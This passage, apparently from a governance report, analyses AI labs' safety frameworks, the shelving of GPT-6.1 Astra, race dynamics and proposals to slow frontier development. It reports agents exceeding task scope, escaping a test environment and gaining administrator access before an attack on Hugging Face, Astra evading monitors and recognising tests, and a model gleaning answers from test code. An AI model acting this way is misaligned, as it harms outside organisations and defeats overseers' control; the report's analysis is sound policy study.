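OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not specified them when it published the framework, as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It could reasonably argue that it never had to stop completely, because it had specified the new safeguards by the time it confirmed the Critical designation. But OpenAI wrote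 the standard when the model that had to meet it already existed, which a framework is supposed to prevent.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it said it needed to go beyond the current framework and promised to revise it. It then designated and released Astra using the old thresholds, and in late October Help Net Security was still describing the April 2025 version. The 2025 wording was weaker than a promise, but OpenAI didn't make the update when it had expected to.

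None of this proves that Astra's safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI took several measures that the framework did not require, such as monitoring customers' tasks for misbehaviour by the model. The company seems to have improvised a fairly serious response to a case that its rules mostly did not cover.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the public release in September because internal testing showed that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks, as an ITPro headline also indicated. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for this fault. Under the framework, a model's tendency to follow instructions is one of several possible arguments that it is safe to release, and that argument had failed for GPT-6.1 Astra.

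The two decisions therefore concerned different risks. Astra was dangerous because of its capabilities, and OpenAI judged that it could keep users from accessing the most dangerous ones. GPT-6.1 Astra tended to go beyond what users asked, and filters on requests cannot prevent that when the request itself is innocent.

Shelving the model is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than most of its launches, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve it. Business customers wouldn't want an agent that ignores its limits, and another incident like the one involving Hugging Face would have been a disaster for the company. OpenAI also kept selling smaller models from the same generation.

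Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5, also in September, was more conventional. The company found that the model had reached one of its chemical and biological thresholds but not a higher one, and released it. The release depended partly on the finding that the model had not reached the higher threshold, and a negative finding like this is harder to establish than a positive one. A single working attack on a browser shows that a model can attack browsers, but a bad result on a test of pathogen design could reflect either a lack of ability or a poor test.

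OpenAI relied on the same kind of negative finding for Astra, which it rated High but not Critical in biology. On one new test, Astra had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. The best score from any version was 0.45, well below the danger level of 0.75 that OpenAI had set. However, the test involved existing viruses, while the danger is that someone might design a new one. OpenAI has retired two older tests of this ability. In one, some versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from the name of a variable in the test's software.

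### Safety cases

Because thresholds depend heavily on tests detecting danger, OpenAI has begun to require safety cases as well. These are structured arguments that a system is safe, which regulators and companies already use in aviation and nuclear power. A developer using thresholds adds protections when tests show that a model is dangerous, but with a safety case it has to show that the model is safe before going ahead, so a lack of evidence counts against the model.

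For an AI agent, the main claim might be that it will not damage any system outside the company. The developer would divide this into three smaller claims, each needing its own evidence: that the agent can't reach the internet, that it wouldn't try to, and that monitors would stop it if it tried. A reviewer could then look for the weakest claim and for ways all three might fail together.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This would move the decision to well before release, which makes sense after an incident in which the harm occurred during testing. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that it would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each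 new level of capability brings behaviour nobody had predicted. In November OpenAI reported that safety cases and its other new requirements were slowing its releases.

Astra shows why a convincing safety case would be difficult to make. The model can sometimes evade monitors when asked to, which weakens the claim that they would catch misbehaviour. It may also recognise when it is being tested, so the tests are weaker evidence that it wouldn't misbehave. OpenAI could still combine these two arguments with strong isolation, but it has to give up much of that isolation to release a model meant to work on customers' computers.

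### Clauses that depend on rivals

Frameworks also contain exceptions that depend on what other companies do. Under OpenAI's, the company may reduce its own requirements in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

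The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause resembles the marginal-risk argument for open weights. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model that lacks safeguards, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may mostly inconvenience honest users. The clause's conditions are also stricter than critics might expect, because OpenAI can't use it secretly or just lower its safeguards to match the worst competitor's.

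The clause is weak because OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. It also sets a low standard, since OpenAI need only be slightly more careful than a reckless rival. If that rival became more reckless still, the clause would let OpenAI lower its own safeguards almost as far. The argument for the clause applies better to a person who wants one specific piece of dangerous help than to a model that might act on its own, because a second company's uncontrolled agents add to the damage done by the first company's.

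In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI claimed that Astra's safeguards were sufficient under the ordinary rules, without using this exception. Rivals can also influence decisions under the ordinary rules, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a competitor's carelessness could affect a decision without any public acknowledgement. DeepSeek's policy explicitly depends on competitors, since it sorts models by comparing them with the strongest that others have released.

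In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The change is consistent with the company's founding argument that careful developers need to stay at the frontier. If Anthropic paused alone while less careful companies continued, the world might get equally dangerous models with worse protection, and Anthropic would lose much of its influence over how others behave.

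This argument has some force, but it applies in almost any competitive market, so it could excuse a company from pausing when a pause would be most useful. The old pledge was valuable because it applied regardless of what competitors did, which gave employees, customers and regulators something definite to hold the company to. In November Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back models even when doing so would hurt the company. It may well do so, but outsiders can't tell in advance when it would, and saying that it might pause is a weaker commitment than the old pledge.

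OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would reduce this problem by holding all leading developers to the same thresholds. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), one aim is to keep cautious companies from suffering commercially, and developers would first have to prove that they can monitor their models well enough. That would be hard for OpenAI itself, given what it found about Astra. It is still only a proposal, and someone other than the developers would need to decide when a model had crossed a shared threshold.

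### What the law adds

Laws now require some of these voluntary practices. California's SB 53, which the New York and Illinois laws resemble, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, in addition to the confidential reports on internal use. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

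In May, OpenAI (2026) responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. The company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says that it goes beyond the law in places. The newer document is broader in at least one respect, because it lists loss of control as a risk in its own right, while the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for it. OpenAI defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

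Neither California nor the European Union requires a regulator to approve a model before its release, so the company still decides when its safeguards are good enough. Their laws mainly make it harder for a company to publish a safety framework and then ignore it. This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, because a framework with few definite requirements is harder to violate.

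In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's published reports don't show whether that is true, because they include its reasons for each release but not what its leaders said to one another about the launch date. A court could order the company to hand over records of those conversations, so the lawsuit may reveal more about its conduct than the reports do.

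## How competition changes release decisions

A developer can release a model too early because a rival is about to launch a better one. Other possible causes are a need for revenue, overconfident managers, or a test environment that nobody checked properly. These causes need different remedies. An agreement among developers to slow down would relieve the pressure from rivals, but it wouldn't fix a badly configured test.

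### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out the best-known model of a race between teams to build the first transformative AI. The model assumes that only the first one matters. In the simplest version, two teams compete, and each knows both teams' capabilities. The leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ (delta).

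Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of capability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if either team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e, called enmity, is the loss from a rival's safe win. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

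Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The follower can then do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win. It gets 1 − e with probability s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It then wins, with an expected payoff of almost s − Δ.

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ. This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, and s can't exceed 1, so it chooses min(1, Δ/e). With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

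| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

When e is 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's success, so it will take any risk that gives it a chance of winning. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the follower could overtake only by cutting its own safety below zero. When e is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, because the follower would get 0.8 from staying behind and slightly less than 0.8 from overtaking.

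A race therefore becomes safer if the leader is further ahead or if the teams mind losing less. OpenAI's old pledge to assist a careful rival that came close to AGI would have made losing matter less. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks on average when they know one another's capabilities. If two teams know they are almost level, each can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race.

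### Where real markets differ

The model assumes a single prize, but frontier developers sell a series of AI systems, and a company that loses first place can regain it with its next release. The model also assumes that everyone knows who is ahead, while in practice developers keep some of their strongest systems private. Finally, it treats safety purely as a cost, but some safety work makes a product more valuable, since a business will pay more for an agent that stays within its instructions.

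In many industries, cutting corners on safety can lose a company money because customers, courts and regulators punish those that sell unsafe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, argues that these pressures are weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge whether a system is safe and regulation lags behind the technology. Developers then have a collective action problem, in which each might prefer that all of them were careful but none wants to be the only one.

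The paper identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust the others to cooperate, they gain more when everyone cooperates, they lose less by being careful alone, they gain less by exploiting a rival's caution, and they all suffer when nobody is careful. For example, outside inspectors could increase trust and fines could reduce the gain from cheating, even if no company is far ahead.

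Competition can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in a practice after a few candidates had mentioned it. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* questions this evidence, because candidates may praise a practice mainly to get the job.

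### The pressures on a release date

A new model doesn't stay the best for long. According to Epoch AI, the median lead at the top of its capability index has lasted about seven weeks. If a developer spends two extra months on testing, its model may no longer be the best when it goes on sale. Business customers can also change supplier fairly easily. For example, Anthropic offered Cursor more computing power when OpenAI was threatening to leave.

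Low prices give developers a reason to cut back on safeguards that use a lot of computing power. If monitoring customers added about 20% to computing costs, as OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra did, a rival that did no monitoring could charge about 17% less and cover its computing costs just as well. Safeguards for a simple chat probably cost much less, but the incentive to economise on them grows when prices fall, as they did with GPT-6.1 Terra.

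Developers also have to satisfy investors. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors who have paid that much expect growth. According to the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. This warning may give Anthropic some legal protection if it slows down, but shareholders can still sell their shares.

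National rivalry makes a pause harder to justify politically. Amodei argues against stopping AI development, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, a somewhat longer lead than the published estimates for open weights suggest. In the race model, an official who considers a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster has an e of 1 and would accept a great deal of risk to prevent that victory.

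### Evidence that rivalry shortens testing

The most direct evidence is in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025), which reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. People familiar with the testing blamed the shorter schedule on pressure to launch quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

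Automation could explain some of the reduction, since software can run tests in an afternoon that once took a team several weeks. But it doesn't easily replace two months of people trying different ways to make a model do something dangerous. The report is good evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing but weaker evidence of why, because the explanation came from unnamed people. It describes the company's practice in early 2025, and OpenAI has since added safety reviews that it says slow its releases.

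The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of 16 November 2026 covers more recent events but says less about rivals. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law against unfair business practices. It alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its security was too weak to contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents had already escaped from the test environment, and that groups of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

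OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations.

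California could prove its case without showing that competition was to blame. It blames OpenAI's culture of putting growth first, but a company with no rivals could have the same culture. Pusateri's defence also fits more than one explanation. Every laboratory might have the same problem because they are all rushing, or because nobody yet knows how to control these models. Mistakes by contractors are another possible cause. According to an ITPro headline, the testing company Irregular was the source of "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hurry makes such errors more likely, but people also make them when they aren't rushed.

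The clearest sign of rivalry would be a company changing its plans after a competitor's move. Anthropic says it held back its first Claude until others had nearly caught up, which fits this description but has two explanations. Rivals' progress gave Anthropic more to lose by waiting, and it also reduced the harm that releasing Claude could add. The clauses in safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do combine the same two reasons, so outsiders would have trouble telling which reason had led a company to use them.

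### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 suggest that competition does not always override caution. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused again, for 11 days, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

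According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, because expensive processors may have stood idle and rivals carried on working. But the cost doesn't seem to have been ruinous. The company released Astra sixteen days after announcing the August pause, and in November its best public model was still close to Anthropic's. OpenAI also had strong self-interested reasons to pause, since another attack on an outside company would have brought more lawsuits.

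Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. The delay probably hurt Meta less than it would have hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising and was not leading in AI.

Anthropic's delay is more unusual because no incident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said Anthropic needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’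 on AI* (2026) reports his claim that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

Anthropic's six-week delay does not show how much time in first place it gave up, even though the delay is almost as long as Epoch's median lead of about seven weeks. Epoch's figure is about models that people can already use, while Anthropic postponed the start of a process that takes months. Anthropic might make up the lost time by training on more computers, or lose more time later. Half of all leads last longer than the median, and a company can end its own model's lead by releasing a better one. OpenAI also lost time that autumn, so the gap between the companies may hardly have changed.

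Outsiders can't tell when Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Tech Trenches is also sceptical, but it gives the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic disclosed a postponement of "more than a month" in its S-1 on 26 October, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties.

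The blog also points out that Anthropic's customers barely noticed the delay. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and the 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos in November. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning Amodei announced the delay, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic may have lost more by holding Mythos back from February to June. Amodei said in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

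Together, these decisions show that leading developers can slow down for a few weeks and remain competitive. They leave open what a company would do if a safe release required a year of work while a rival was ready to launch. The race model predicts roughly this pattern, because a leader can take some extra care as long as it stays ahead.

### Proposals to slow everyone at once

A company that fears losing its lead would find it easier to slow down if its rivals had to do the same. In July 2026, 1,134 staff at AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can't force the whole industry to slow down, but companies that compete for scarce researchers have a reason to listen to them.

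#### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that AI capabilities were advancing too fast for work on their risks to keep up. His plan had three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Companies could take only the first step without government action.

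Amodei's November essay proposed American legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. The law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. According to Tech Trenches, a government agency would set capability thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without matching safeguards. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from being sued.

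The most specific part is the speed limit, which would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor without human guidance. The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August to October. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this estimate.

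Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls it hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that once AI starts improving itself, it needs six more generations to become dangerous. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days, while the longer period that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants in law would add 360 to 540. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

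A waiting period also requires someone to decide which models advance the frontier and which research improves capabilities. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, safety and security, but a better way to train a model to follow instructions could count as either safety or capability research. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could decide such cases. Zvi doubts that the other parts of the proposal would be easy to enforce, and argues that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed very little.

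#### Perplexity as a shared limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends that developers compare models by how well they predict text, a measurement that might be harder to dispute.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its perplexity, a researcher runs it on a text it has not seen in training and notes the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the average loss is:

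L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

This number, L, is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. The perplexity is e^L, where e is about 2.718, and a lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports the scores OpenAI published from tests on its internal computer code. The right-hand column shows them converted, on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural.

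| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | About 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | About 2.5 |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | About 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people can better understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

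Developers already calculate perplexity during training, so they could stop before finishing a model. Perplexity also reflects more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But a model's score depends on the test text and on how its software divides text into tokens, so one company's 0.76 might be another's 0.85. Developers could partly solve this by using the same secret test text and averaging the loss over characters instead of tokens. An independent party would have to keep the text out of everyone's training data.

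A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable because of what OpenAI did after pretraining, including training it to reason at length. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity, and wants to use other measurements too. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind also object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

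Publishing the scores could lead developers to take more risks. Pachocki accepts that it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Armstrong and colleagues found that teams tend to take more risks when they know more about each other's positions. A shared limit might offset this, but OpenAI published its scores before anyone had agreed to one.

#### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

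On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI included Pachocki's idea in a broader proposal to limit superintelligence, *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI). Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

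The proposals differ most in who would enforce them:

| Proposal | Rule | Enforcer | Main measurement problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Slow the pace of frontier development | None | Defining the pace |
| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace, coordination with China | Companies for the first step, governments for the others | Judging whether safety work is keeping up |
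| Amodei, November | Five legal requirements, including a wait of 60 to 90 days | A government agency | Deciding which models advance the frontier and which research the wait covers |
| Pachocki, November | No crossing a shared limit until monitoring improves | Not specified | Comparing scores between companies and counting progress after pretraining |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Limits on superintelligence relative to people, with safeguards before each step | Not specified | Comparing a model's general ability with a person's |

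#### Objections to a common slowdown

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like a cartel. This risk applies mainly to Pachocki's and OpenAI's proposals, if companies adopt them privately. Amodei's legislation largely avoids it because companies would be obeying a law, and Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids it because the company acts alone. Companies in other industries write safety standards together legally, so antitrust is more a reason to involve the government than to abandon coordination.

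The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer, because if Chinese developers didn't wait and everything else stayed the same, a 90-day wait for each generation would eliminate a six-month lead in two generations and a twelve-month lead in about four. Amodei replies that the United States can preserve its lead through export controls on chips and still take reasonable precautions. Distillation also supports his case, because companies that learn partly by copying American models would slow down if those models were released more slowly. But this effect would disappear if a Chinese company reached the frontier through its own research, so a long slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation.

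Critics also suspect the leading companies want rules that burden smaller competitors. The blog Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic can easily pay for government tests and embedded evaluators after raising $81 billion, while a new company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with much less money. It compares Amodei's essay with a draft bill that, as Politico reported in October, Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules. An Anthropic employee later said the company would change the wording on state laws.

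That history is a good reason to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports in Congress rather than by its chief executive's essays. It is a weaker reason to oppose waiting periods, which would set back the leading companies the most because they have the best models to use for research. A fixed limit on capability would also stop the leaders first. But followers could catch up while the leaders waited, and the race model implies that the leaders would have less room for caution once the limit was lifted.

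## Who gains power from centralised and distributed access

A law that slowed the leading developers would still leave them in control of the strongest models. Some people think this is safer than letting everyone have a copy, and others think it is more dangerous.

### Four powers over a model

Power over a model includes the power to use it, adapt it (for example by fine-tuning), inspect how it works and how its developer trained it, and withdraw it from others.

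| Channel | Use | Adapt | Inspect | Withdraw from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Anyone who meets the terms | The developer; customers only as far as it allows | The developer; others see mainly the answers | The developer, its cloud partners and sometimes a government |
| Gated access | Approved users | The developer; approved users only as far as it allows | The developer and any evaluators it admits | The developer and sometimes a government |
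| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware or a willing host | Anyone with the weights and hardware | Anyone with the weights, though usually not the training data | Nobody, once people have copies; a host can still cut off its own customers |
| Internal deployment | Staff whom the developer chooses | The developer | The developer and any evaluators it admits | The developer's leaders |

A developer with a billion users has shared the power to use its models very widely but kept most of the other powers over them. If it publishes the weights, other people can also adapt and inspect the models. Nobody, including the developer, can then withdraw them, so dissidents and terrorists are equally protected from losing access.

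### The case for distribution

Mark Zuckerberg made a well-known version of this case in July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. The letter's argument has four steps:

1. AI systems have begun to improve themselves, slowly, and superintelligence is in sight.
2. It is still an open question what people will direct it towards.
3. Progress has always come from people pursuing their own aspirations. Two hundred years ago 90% of people farmed to survive, and technology has since freed most of them to do other things.
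4. Everyone should therefore have a personal superintelligence to direct, instead of living on a "dole" from a central system that has automated all valuable work.

The history of farming supports this less than Zuckerberg suggests. Machines freed people from farm work largely by automating it, and he criticises other companies for pursuing automation. The value of liberty supports the fourth step better, since people disagree about what makes a good life and most want to decide for themselves.

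Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might publish less. Meta has since kept its strongest models closed. In the letter, Zuckerberg therefore argues for giving everyone the use of superintelligence but promises nothing about the other three powers.

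In August 2026 Zuckerberg added a safety argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, claiming that people with competing interests keep one another in check as long as none of them has far more power than the rest. He argues that the only person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, the only person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, defenders would use it to secure every system.

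The court example works because a judge hears both sides and holds them to the same rules, but hacking has no judge. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to find and repair all of them, and the slow repairs in 2026 show that a strong model doesn't make defenders safe quickly. Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He wants defenders to have more computing power than attackers and sometimes better models, and he proposes giving the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems early. This is sensible, but it relies on giving defenders more than everyone else rather than treating everyone equally.

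Unequal access to computing power creates another inequality. Meta plans to offer free versions of its AI to billions of people and to auction extra computing power. A landlord who could afford a thousand times as much computing power as a tenant might have an AI lawyer study every relevant judgment, while the tenant's free one drafted a single letter.

Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Zuckerberg's theory. He concedes that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. His solution is for Meta, other developers and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. Everyone else would then depend on a few companies to keep their promise to use most of their capacity this way.

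Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, makes a more selective case. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that delaying technology is usually very harmful but that AI is fundamentally different from other technologies. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, he wants people to build defences instead of giving governments control of AI to protect everyone. He calls this d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he favours technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help people do harm, and that spread power instead of letting an elite decide what is right for everyone.

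An open-source vaccine that local factories can make meets both conditions. Big Think also cites a phone chip that stays secure even if someone hacks the rest of the device. A frontier model meets the second condition better than the first, because the same ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Buterin's argument therefore supports publishing vaccine designs more strongly than publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking.

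Buterin also worries that a balance of power among many AIs would be unstable. He wrote in 2023 that this worry came from experience with Ethereum, whose developers tried to stop any one program or group from dominating the network.

His optimism rests partly on past cases in which one generation of technology caused a problem, such as smog, and the next fixed it. But this pattern fails if the first disaster is too large to recover from. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that attack being easier than defence in one field isn't a failure in itself. That may be true of hacking, since a hospital can go back to paper records for a week, but it is much less reassuring for a pathogen that spreads before anyone has a vaccine.

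### Whether a hosted assistant distributes power

Suppose a shopkeeper uses Meta's hosted assistant to order stock, write to suppliers and prepare a legal complaint against Meta. The assistant gives her more power by letting her do work she would otherwise have to pay a professional for. But she can't check whether it helps her as well with this complaint as it would with one against another company, and Meta can close her account.

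Meta's advertising business gives users a reason to check whose interests its agents serve. PPC Land, a marketing publication, noted that Zuckerberg's 2026 letter uses "balance of power" 23 times and never mentions advertising, although $59.36 billion of advertising revenue in a single quarter helps pay for the computing power it describes. An assistant that orders stock could favour suppliers that pay Meta. Zuckerberg promises that Meta's agents will serve each person's goals and not the company's, but users of a hosted model would struggle to verify this.

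Privacy is a related problem. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with its service, though it had recently added an incognito mode. Zuckerberg has promised a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see what people ask. This would reduce Meta's power over its users, but it would also stop the company from monitoring those conversations for misuse, and the ability to monitor is one of the main safety arguments for hosting. In the same letter, he says developers should help the police identify people who misuse their systems, which Meta could hardly do from conversations it cannot see.

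One critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) thought people needed shared access to open systems to protect themselves from AI hacking. But he said only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. That claim is too strong, since a hospital that runs its own copy of an open Meta model also benefits. The criticism applies better to Meta's hosted assistant, because Meta can change or withdraw it.

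CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a similar argument about closed systems in general from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. He claims that proprietary AI will soon mediate everyone's "digital diet" and is a greater short-term danger to society than misuse of open models. Meta's hosted assistant is now proprietary.

### The case for central control

The case for central control begins with the claim that in some fields attack is much easier than defence. For example, it might become cheap to engineer a harmful microbe and remain extremely expensive to protect everyone from it. If so, the danger grows with the number of people who have the ability. If each of *n* holders has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does is:

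1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, ten holders would create a risk of about 1% a year, and a thousand would create a risk of about 63%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real people are not equally dangerous and do not act independently. But they show why a society can tolerate some technologies only while very few people have them.

The other main premise is that nobody can withdraw a published model. If a host discovers after launch that its model can help design the microbe, the host can at least stop *n* from growing.

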